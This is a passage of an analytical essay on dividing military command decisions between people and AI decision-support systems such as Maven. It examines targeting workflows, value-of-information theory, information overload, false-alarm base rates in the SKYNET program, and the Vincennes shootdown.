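# Dividing command decisions between human judgement and algorithmic analysis

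## What do commanders decide, and what do decision-support systems do?

A command decision is a choice by a person with legal authority over forces about what those forces will do, such as whether to hold a bridge, which battery gets the last shells, or whether to bomb a building tonight or watch it for another day. Commanders make these choices under uncertainty and usually under time pressure. They have long relied on staff to collect and digest information, and increasingly they also rely on decision-support systems. This software gathers and analyses data and offers findings or recommendations, which a person may accept, change or reject. Armed forces now have to decide which parts of a decision the software can do, which parts people must do, and who is accountable for the result.

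### Commanders and their staffs

The commander sets the aim, decides how much risk to accept, chooses a plan, and is accountable for the outcome. Nearly everything else is staff work. Intelligence officers estimate where the enemy is and what he may do next. Operations officers draw up complete plans, called courses of action, for the commander to compare. Logisticians check whether there is enough fuel and ammunition to carry them out, and lawyers advise on what the law of war permits. Once the commander has chosen, the staff turns the chosen plan into orders.

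During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley ran the air campaign, with almost 2,000 coalition aircraft and more than 40,000 people under him, according to the U.S. Air Force's *CFACC provides guidance for coalition air campaign*. Nobody can follow that many aircraft, so other people must have sorted and trimmed the information before it reached him. Senior commanders ordinarily work this way, with or without software.

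Staff work also determines how quickly a commander's decision is carried out. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the whole invasion, could decide at once that a couple of dozen known targets had become urgent. But the planning cycle for air strikes took 72 hours, so the bombs fell three or four days later. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall his frustration, which one of them saw in person, in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

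Militaries sort decisions into levels by how much of a war they cover. At the tactical level, a unit fights a particular engagement. An air-defence crew, for example, judges whether the object on its radar is a threat and which interceptor can reach it. At the operational level, a headquarters arranges many engagements, across a region and over weeks, into a campaign. It decides what to strike first and where to send scarce aircraft. Strategy, the choice of the war's aims, is the level above both. In the United States, the largest operational headquarters are the combatant commands, such as Central Command for the Middle East.

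The level matters for software because it changes the kind of prediction required. Software can use physical laws to calculate where a missile will land, but not what an enemy general will do next week. In a report on decision support at the operational level, CSET warns that analysts lack both accurate models of human behaviour and directly observed data about it. A system's good record at recognising vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its forecasts of intentions are.

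The usual shorthand for all this activity is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting reports, and orienting means making sense of them in the light of experience and expectations. A decision and an action follow, the situation changes, and the loop starts again. Software is appealing because a side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has passed. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that leaders who see the fast steps may underestimate the time people need for the slow ones.

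### The targeting cycle

Applied to strikes, the loop becomes the targeting cycle. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the cycle is practised by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees.

1. Someone watching the footage, or an algorithm, notices the vehicle.
2. Analysts identify it: a rocket launcher, say, and not a lorry carrying pipes.
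3. They fix its position precisely enough for a weapon to hit it.
4. The staff drops it from the list if it is not a lawful and valid target.
5. If it stays on the list, the staff ranks it against everything else there.
6. Planners match it to a unit that is in range and has a suitable munition.
7. A person with the authority to do so approves the strike, and the unit fires.
8. Analysts look at new imagery to judge the damage, and the target either leaves the list or goes round again.

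These steps call for different abilities. Whether the object is a launcher is a question of fact that a better picture may settle. Deciding whether destroying it justifies the danger to the family in the house next door takes judgement, however good the picture is.

Staffs run the cycle at two speeds. They know about deliberate targets early enough to plan for them. Dynamic targets turn up unexpectedly, and the few aircraft on alert can deal with only a small number of them. Both kinds of targeting depend on current records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists kept in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at separate headquarters. If planners move a site to the no-strike list, someone working from an older copy could still target it, and civilians could die.

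### What makes software a decision-support system

The literature has no agreed definition of a decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a working definition, in which a military decision-support system uses a variety of AI tools and performs all six of these functions.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in one continuously updated store | Sensor reports, imagery, weather, logistics records, social media |
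| Generate | Produces findings and suggestions suited to the user's role | For a logistics planner, the units likeliest to run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer's screen for one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that put a decision into effect | Sending target data and fire orders to an artillery unit after a person approves |
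| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture, cut to what they may see | A summary for an ally with the restricted parts removed |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Reading the status of guns from the Army's artillery-control software, so that nobody retypes it |

Most of the table concerns moving and displaying data, which probably takes up more of a headquarters' time than the phrase "AI-enabled warfare" suggests. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and intelligence officer, said in March 2026 that his colleagues once spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. The remark, which appears in the Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, is his impression, not a measurement. "Generate" is the function that bears on the content of a decision,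 because a ranked list of suggestions shapes what a commander considers.

With a decision-support system, a person must approve before anything fires. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s as early examples, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched them to that mode.

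That line is clear in principle but can blur in practice. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that he could see little of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), concludes that such detections let people take a smaller part in targeting and so narrow the gap between assisted and automatic attack.

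### The Maven Smart System

The targeter was using the Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support platform, which the data company Palantir developed. It is part of Project Maven, a wider Pentagon effort that also includes algorithms that recognise objects in imagery. The platform displays those detections on a map, together with all the other information a headquarters has.

The project began because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. Cukor proposed using AI to screen it first. According to Kraus, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. The first algorithms reached special operators in Somalia within the year,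 but at that stage more than half of the detections were wrong. Google, an early partner, declined to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype for a common display gradually won out over its rivals. The 18th Airborne Corps started testing the platform for targeting in 2020.

By 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, a figure CSIS takes from Manson's book. These include drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents, many in formats not designed to work together. Defense officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

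Computer vision software, which is trained to recognise things in images, scans satellite pictures and drone video, draws a yellow box around each possible target and can count vehicles or people. Analysts then check the labels. On one screen, a user can select a detected object, see which aircraft or guns could reach it, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. A separate AI algorithm ranks the candidate weapons. The case for automating the first look at the imagery is strong. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

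Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, arrived later, and their work is harder to check. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that they help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, develop possible courses of action and find patterns over time among thousands of detections. In Boyd's terms, computer vision helps people observe, while language models are beginning to help them orient. The models also do clerical work, such as looking up the rules on which intelligence an ally may see. Much of the public account comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it explains the models' intended uses better than it shows how well they perform.

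According to reports cited by CSIS, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the 2026 war with Iran. In a dispute with the Pentagon that year, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their military products, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from it. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, Maven would use.

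### How far Maven has spread, and how fast it works

Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and covered five combatant commands; a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO has bought its own version.

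Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum of 9 March 2026 to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings steadier funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. The old licence had covered selected units on a single secret network. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is moving into supply and budgeting. The Army is developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

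Claims about speed call for more caution than claims about users. According to GZERO Media, Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. CSIS notes that an anonymous official in her book also described a fivefold gain in targeting speed. The two figures may well come from one source, and neither is given with an error rate.

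Processing a target also doesn't mean striking it. In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Stanley's count, 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, well under even the older processing figure. Stanley credits Maven with helping to make this possible, but Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the opening tempo "doesn't have to be because of AI". A list of deliberate targets prepared beforehand would also be expected to produce a burst of strikes on the first day, whatever software held it. The count of targets also includes mistaken ones, and the campaign included the strike on a school at Minab.

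### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco open their paper with this claim and use it as the benchmark for what software might do elsewhere. CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. Both sources take the claim from the same passage in Probasco's 2024 brief.

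Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. Her brief states that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion with roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the older one "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The brief cites no source for the comparison and does not say whether it measured performance by targets per day, minutes from detection to firing, or some other measure. Sources also disagree on when the corps did this. The 2026 paper gives 2022, while CSIS gives the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

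The settings differ as well. The corps developed its method in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The 2003 cell worked in a war, over a battlefield that Orban, in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, puts at roughly 500 miles by 700. The cell was part of a much larger air operations centre, and it is unclear from "benefitted from" whether the 2,000 sat in the cell or supported it from elsewhere. If they supported it, a fair count for Maven would add to the 20 the engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the staff of at least 21 companies who contributed software.

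Stanley has described people moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems, and software that ends this copying must free many of them. The reduction would be large even if the true staff figure for 2003 were 200. But even a hundredfold cut in staff doesn't show a commander whether the cell's share of wrong targets rose, fell or stayed the same.

The omission matters more given the Army's ambitions. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, the 20 members of such a cell would have 72 seconds for each decision if they divided the decisions equally and did nothing else, while a single officer who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

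## Why can more information make a decision worse?

The case for connecting 179 data sources to one screen rests on the idea that a commander who knows more will decide better. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an ideal decision-maker, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But his proof depends on conditions that a headquarters often fails to meet, and extra information can then do harm.

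### Good's theorem and its conditions

Good's decision-maker is an ideal Bayesian. She assigns a probability to every possibility and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. She then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a commander has one reserve battalion and two river crossings to defend. She puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent for the northern crossing and 40 per cent for the southern, and the battalion can stop the attack only if it is waiting at the right one. Without more information, she sends it north and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If a drone crew can identify the right crossing 80 per cent of the time and she follows its reports, she succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A crew that was right only 55 per cent of the time would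 not lower her success rate. If it reported "south", her probability for the north would fall only from 60 to 55 per cent, so she would still send the battalion north.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Write *a* for an act, *e* for a possible report and *u* for utility:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[u(a) | e]  ≥  maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[u(a) | e]  =  maxₐ E[u(a)]

On the left, she reads the report and then picks the best act given its contents. In the middle, she must commit to one act whatever the report contains, which is worth exactly as much as deciding with no report (on the right). Choosing after reading can't be worth less than committing to one act, because she can always ignore the report, and it is worth more whenever some possible report would change her choice.

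Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's result in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information still never hurts on average when the evidence is uncertain, as when a blurred image only shifts the odds that a launcher is present. Vague probabilities are a bigger problem. An analyst who can say only that the chance of attack lies "between 30 and 60 per cent" has what philosophers call imprecise beliefs. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's guarantee does not extend to such beliefs under the plausible existing rules for acting on them.

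In practice, the assumption that information is free causes the most trouble, because reading and waiting take time. Suppose that waiting for the drone report makes the battalion late one time in four. Her success rate then drops from 80 per cent to 60, which she could have had without the report. If the delay is any longer, she does better to send the battalion north at once. The usual definition of information overload is similar. Overload begins when a task requires more information than people can process, and both quantities can be measured in time. *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) traces this definition to organisation theorists of the 1970s.

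Good's proof also assumes that observing something does not change it. If a drone circles the northern crossing all afternoon, the enemy may decide to use the southern one.

Finally, the calculation uses the commander's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If she believes the drone crew is right 80 per cent of the time but it is right only 30 per cent of the time, following its reports cuts her success rate from 60 per cent to 30. Double counting and enemy deception cause harm in the same way, by making evidence look stronger than it is.

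### One report counted twice

Analysts can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose they put the odds that a building is a command post at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. An informant then reports that it is one, and such a report is four times as likely if the building is a command post as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 4, a probability of 50 per cent.

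Then an allied service passes on the same informant's account under a different file number. If the staff treat it as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and reach 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A third copy would take them to 94 per cent. The copies add nothing about the building, but a commander who would refuse to strike at 50 per cent might agree at 80.

The correct likelihood ratio for the second report is the one that applies once the first is known. For an exact copy it is 1, since the copy would turn up whether or not the building is a command post. If two informants heard the story from the same cousin, the ratio for the second report is somewhere between 1 and 4. An analyst has to know how each report came about to judge where in that range it falls.

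Connecting more sources creates more chances to count the same evidence twice. One drone video could produce a machine detection, an analyst's label and a line in a written summary, and a map could show all three as separate support for one target. The duplication does a lot of harm if staff count the marks on the map, but little if the software records where each item originated and staff check those records.

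An enemy can also create false agreement between sensors. Suppose a heat signature appears at 80 per cent of real launcher sites and 20 per cent of empty ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. If the enemy then puts heaters at empty sites until 80 per cent of them also show the signature, the ratio falls to 1. Analysts who still use 4 will raise their estimate that a site holds a launcher from 20 to 50 per cent, when they should leave it at 20. If the enemy hides the real launchers as well, the signature becomes evidence that no launcher is there. Extra sensors help only if the decoy cannot fool them. If it fools them all, the staff will mistake a single deception for several independent confirmations.

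### Experiments on experts with more to read

Even accurate and independent information may not improve a judgement. *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA collection for intelligence analysts, brings together evidence on this from other professions. The chapter's main example comes from a talk by the psychologist Paul Slovic, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973).

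Eight experienced horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as its past finishes, the weight it would carry and the jockey's record. Each man chose the 5 facts he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. He then predicted the top five finishers in 40 real past races, with names and dates removed. He did this four times for each race, once with each set of facts, and gave his confidence each time as a percentage.

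The handicappers' average accuracy was the same however many facts they had. Three got worse with more facts, two improved and three did not change, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they had five facts, but they were overconfident when they had more.

The study had only eight participants, and its design made an improvement hard to detect because each man had already picked his most useful facts first. Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study, which the CIA chapter also describes, did not order the evidence by usefulness. He gave 32 psychologists a case file on a man's life in four chronological parts and asked them the same 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their accuracy hardly rose, but their confidence rose sharply. Repetition may explain part of the increase in confidence in both studies, since people who answer the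 same question four times could become surer without learning anything.

Work on medical diagnosis supports the same conclusion and doesn't have that weakness. Arthur Elstein and colleagues found little relation between how thoroughly doctors collected data and how accurate their diagnoses were. Medical students whose strategy was to collect data thoroughly did significantly worse than average. The better diagnosticians seem to have known what to look for because they formed a hypothesis early.

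One explanation is that experts use far less information than they believe. In another of Slovic's studies, stock analysts predicted price rises for 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each factor. A statistical model built from an analyst's predictions described his method better than his own explanation did, and at least eight studies in various fields found the same. Typically, a few factors largely determined the judgement. If a commander weighs reports in this way, most of what she reads will have little effect on her choice, though the amount may still reassure her.

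More data does help when people already know how to use it. Heuer gives the example of a military division's combat readiness, which analysts judge by settled rules, so a better count of working tanks improves the estimate. But when analysts forecast a foreign leader's next move, they depend on their own assumptions about how he thinks and tend to fit new reports to them. Heuer also notes that more reports can reduce confidence when they contradict each other.

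Researchers on information overload claim that past some point, extra information makes decisions worse. They draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which decision quality rises with more information, peaks and then falls. Eppler and Mengis credit the curve to initial work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. Those three also argued that a fairly heavy load can temporarily raise a person's capacity, so the peak may move.

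Eppler and Mengis found 548 articles in a business database and reviewed 97 of them, from marketing, organisation science, accounting and information systems. Results were often contradictory, especially in early marketing experiments on how shoppers choose among products, and critics blamed some of the inconsistency on faulty methods. Even so, they found wide agreement that a heavy information load can make people slower or less accurate. Arnold and colleagues (2023), who reviewed measures for preventing overload, also accept that overload affects decision quality.

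The evidence supports the conclusion that overload is real, but does not establish where it begins in a headquarters. The review's curve is a sketch with no numbers on either axis, and the studies' settings range from supermarkets to bankruptcy prediction. The studies also measure different things. By one definition, which the review links to Schroder, overload starts when people begin to use less of the information they receive. An officer who ignores 30 of 40 reports could meet that definition and still have used the ten that mattered.

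A plateau in accuracy like the handicappers' could also be harder to notice than a decline. A commander who plans to wait until she feels 80 per cent sure will reach that level of confidence if she keeps reading, whether or not she becomes more likely to be right.

### Rare targets in a large population

Even a very accurate program produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. This is a drawback of handing the search to software, which is a natural choice because it can read everything without tiring.

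If a program searches a population of 1,000,000 people that includes 100 targets, detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 targets and about 1,000 innocent people. Only about 8 per cent of its flags will be correct, although it classifies more than 99.8 per cent of the population correctly.

The cause is the base rate, the share of targets in the population. The odds that a randomly chosen person is a target are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio of 900 (90 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent). That is far stronger evidence than most human reports provide, but it raises the odds only to about 9 to 100.

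Widening the search usually makes this worse, because staffs start where they expect to find targets, and the groups they add later contain fewer. The table shows the same program applied to three populations, with invented but plausible numbers of targets.

| People searched | Real targets | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 72 | 10 | 88% |
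| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000,000 | 120 | 108 | 10,000 | 1% |

Screening ten million people instead of one million finds 18 more targets but also flags about 9,000 more innocent people, or 500 for each extra target. If targets had been as common in the added population as in the original one, the share of correct flags would have stayed at 8 per cent, but the staff would still have ten times as many false flags to clear.

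A second check can make the search useful if it is independent of the first. Running another test of the same quality on the 1,090 people flagged in the middle row leaves 81 targets and one innocent person. But if the second test uses the same phone records as the first, it will tend to repeat the first test's mistakes, and the list may barely shrink.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a search of this kind in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of 20 leaked NSA slides from June 2012, describes looking for al-Qaeda couriers in mobile-phone records covering about 55 million phone identities. The records contained only metadata, not conversations. From this, the team worked out where phones travelled and how their owners used them, in order to find people who behaved like known couriers.

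The team trained a program to tell seven known courier phones from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, each time holding back one of the seven to see whether the program could find it. When set to miss half the couriers, the program falsely flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. The team then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

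Over 55 million phones, the higher rate gives about 99,000 false flags, as both Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated. The lower rate gives 4,400. The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better program would have found 50 of them, and about one flag in 90 would have been right. If there were 1,000, about one flag in ten would have been right.

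Those rates are uncertain because they rest on so few phones. The miss rate of half was measured on seven phones, so it depends on three or four of them, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is only eight. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the program.

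Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring was one the team attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov points out that Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report. A phone's movements do not show why its owner travelled.

The team was encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning marked by the agency for surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so the ranking was better than random at finding tasked phones. But it may partly have reflected the agency's own habits. If analysts had earlier chosen phones because of suspicious travel, a program that scores phones on suspicious travel would rank those phones highly whether or not the analysts were right.

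What the NSA did with the results is disputed. Privacy International's headline links SKYNET to thousands of deaths, but the slides do not establish that, since they describe the findings as preliminary and never mention a strike. Popular Science notes that nobody outside the agency knows whether it refined, abandoned or used the method. How bad the error rate is depends greatly on what the list is for. A list that is 1 per cent right could be a reasonable starting point for analysts but would be indefensible as a list of people to attack. The same arithmetic applies to Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants.

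### Filtering by machine

Eppler and Mengis list filters and decision-support systems among the remedies for information overload in the literature, but they also warn that a remedy for one cause of overload can make another worse.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that detailed data should flow up from the field and short, selected guidance should flow back. Software would select that guidance using the commander's critical information requirements, a handful of questions whose answers could change the plan. A battalion commander who might now receive 40 updates about collapsed bridges would instead receive a single message that the main supply route is compromised, with an alternative and a deadline.

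Filtering reports could help a commander a great deal. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a day and 20 of them matter. A filter that passes 90 per cent of those 20 and 1 per cent of the rest would show her about 118 reports, including 18 that matter. She could read that many, but she would miss the other two important reports without knowing it, because she could not tell a discarded report from one that was never sent.

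Which reports a filter drops depends on its rule for relevance. If the commander asks where the enemy's armour is, a filter built around that question may drop a report that families have moved into a building on the target list. Staff officers make such mistakes too, but a commander can ask an officer what he left out and why. A machine-learned filter may have no rule written in terms she could inspect. As a partial safeguard, people can read a random sample of the rejected reports to estimate how much the filter misses. Matei and Reed describe a design in which staff review the accuracy of alerts and adjust the thresholds. This review would catch false alarms more readily than reports that never triggered an alert.

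Evidence that filters improve decisions is thin. Their article opens with a Ukrainian captain calling in a strike from an uncluttered display, but the scene is fictional, according to their notes. They do cite one trial, a student simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, but that result measures speed, not the quality of decisions. They also propose to track trust by counting how often commanders adopt the system's recommendations, but the count would rise just as much if commanders adopted bad ones.

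A summary made only from a set of reports can't contain more information about the situation than the reports do, a mathematical limit called the data-processing inequality. A commander with unlimited time could do at least as well with the reports alone, since she could write the summary herself. But if she has perhaps ten minutes, a good summary may be far more useful than 40 reports she won't finish. A language model can add general knowledge from its training, such as how long a certain type of bridge takes to repair, but it can't determine whether a particular bridge is still standing unless a report shows it. If the model fills that gap with what is usually true, the result may read like an observation.

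The handicappers' results offer some support for short lists, since they did as well with five facts as with forty and were less overconfident. But each handicapper had chosen his own five facts. A filter that selects information to answer questions the commander wrote herself is closer to their situation than one that judges relevance based on past clicks.

Summaries can also hide double counting. Suppose 38 of the 40 bridge updates repeat a single drone sighting, and the other two come from drivers who crossed an hour later. A commander who reads "main supply route compromised" can't correct for the repetition, because the summary doesn't say where the reports came from. If it included one more line giving the number of independent sources and any that disagree, she could see that she ought to call the drivers.

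## Did more data improve decisions in earlier operations?

Armed forces connected sensors to screens long before headquarters used machine learning, and some of those efforts left detailed records. In two sets of US exercises, the better-connected force fought much better. Official inquiries into three wartime disasters also show what data people had in front of them when they fired on civilians or allies.

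### Fighter pilots with and without Link 16

In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows the positions of other aircraft on a cockpit screen. RAND, a US research organisation, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties in mock battles that ranged from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. A radar aircraft, the AWACS, directed the F-15s in both groups.

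With voice radio alone, the F-15s "killed" 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost by day and 3.62 by night. With Link 16, the ratios were 8.11 by day and 9.40 by night, about 2.6 times as high.

The reason seems to be that speech is slow. The AWACS radar sweeps the sky every ten seconds, and in that time its controllers can describe only about three aircraft by voice. RAND treats a report more than ten seconds old as useless, because a fast jet will have moved too far. A four-against-four fight involves nine aircraft, including the AWACS, so the first reports are out of date long before the controller reaches the last aircraft. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position, and every fighter on the network receives them all.

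Link 16 gave pilots more data but less work, because they no longer had to build a picture in their heads from what they heard over the radio. This is probably why they escaped the overload that laboratory studies describe. Pilots told RAND that a flight leader could now send his wingman to attack instead of keeping him on guard, and that a fighter could manoeuvre into a good position before its own radar had found the enemy.

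The new tactics also make the result harder to interpret. RAND notes that using the wingman as an attacker effectively doubles the firepower, so some of the gain may have come from the added firepower, though the pilots needed the data to use the wingman this way safely. The mock enemy had only voice radio throughout, so the trials don't show what happens when both sides have a data link. RAND believed that training was similar in the two groups but did not measure it. It also had no data on how pilots made decisions during the fights, so it used a model and formal interviews with two pilots instead.

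The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which helped to pay for the study, also had a stake in the result. Its project monitor, John Garstka, had co-written the theory of networked warfare that RAND was testing. Even so, the difference was large both by day and by night. The study is good evidence that the link helped pilots win mock battles, though it is weaker evidence of how the link helped them.

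### The Stryker brigade

RAND found a similar advantage on the ground when it studied a Stryker brigade, a US Army infantry formation that rides in armoured vehicles fitted with networked command computers. It compared the brigade's performance in a May 2003 training exercise with that of a light infantry brigade that had no such network. The Stryker brigade had significantly better information and was more effective, according to Aviation Week's *SBCT exercise showed benefits of net-centric operation, RAND says*. By RAND's figures, the light brigade lost about ten soldiers for each enemy casualty and the Stryker brigade lost about one.

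The two brigades differed in much more than their networks. Light infantry mostly walk, and a unit in armoured vehicles would probably lose fewer soldiers even with the same radios. The F-15s in the Link 16 trials at least had the same airframes and sensors. Comparing only two brigades also can't separate the effect of a network from the effects of a good commander or good luck.

The equipment did less well in Iraq. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) describes a leaked Army report that the first Stryker brigade there had command systems that were slow, overheated and had trouble working with one another. RAND's *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007) compares two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had only limited digital communications, to try to measure the network's value in the war. All three units served in northern Iraq between 2003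 and 2005, but they served one after another while the insurgency was changing, so differences in their results could have come from those changes as easily as from the network.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded what its radar tracked and which buttons most operators pressed. *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), a Navy admiral's official inquiry, could therefore compare the recordings with what the crew said they had seen.

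| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; several remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing; one operator remembered 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, used by civil and military aircraft | A brief Mode II signal, used by military aircraft |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Off the usual line and turning to attack |
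| Type of aircraft | None; Aegis could not determine it | Iranian F-14 fighter |

The F-14 label came from a single signal. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But his transponder reader did not follow the aircraft and kept picking up signals from the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that it could have detected a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague typed the label onto one of the large screens in front of the captain.

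Those screens could not show altitude, so to check it, someone had to read the figures on his own console. In the last minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on as fact without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data.

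Navy medical officers suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty thought the operator might also have misread his console, or read out the shrinking range and been misheard. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* offers a different explanation, that the report of a descent correctly described another aircraft. It says the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. Fogarty's timeline partly fits this account, since an operator did call up 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the wrong speed that a crew member remembered. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and Fogarty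 found no mix-up of track 4131 on the data link between ships. The page is too weak a source to overturn the inquiry, though a mix-up of track numbers would put more of the blame on the system's design.

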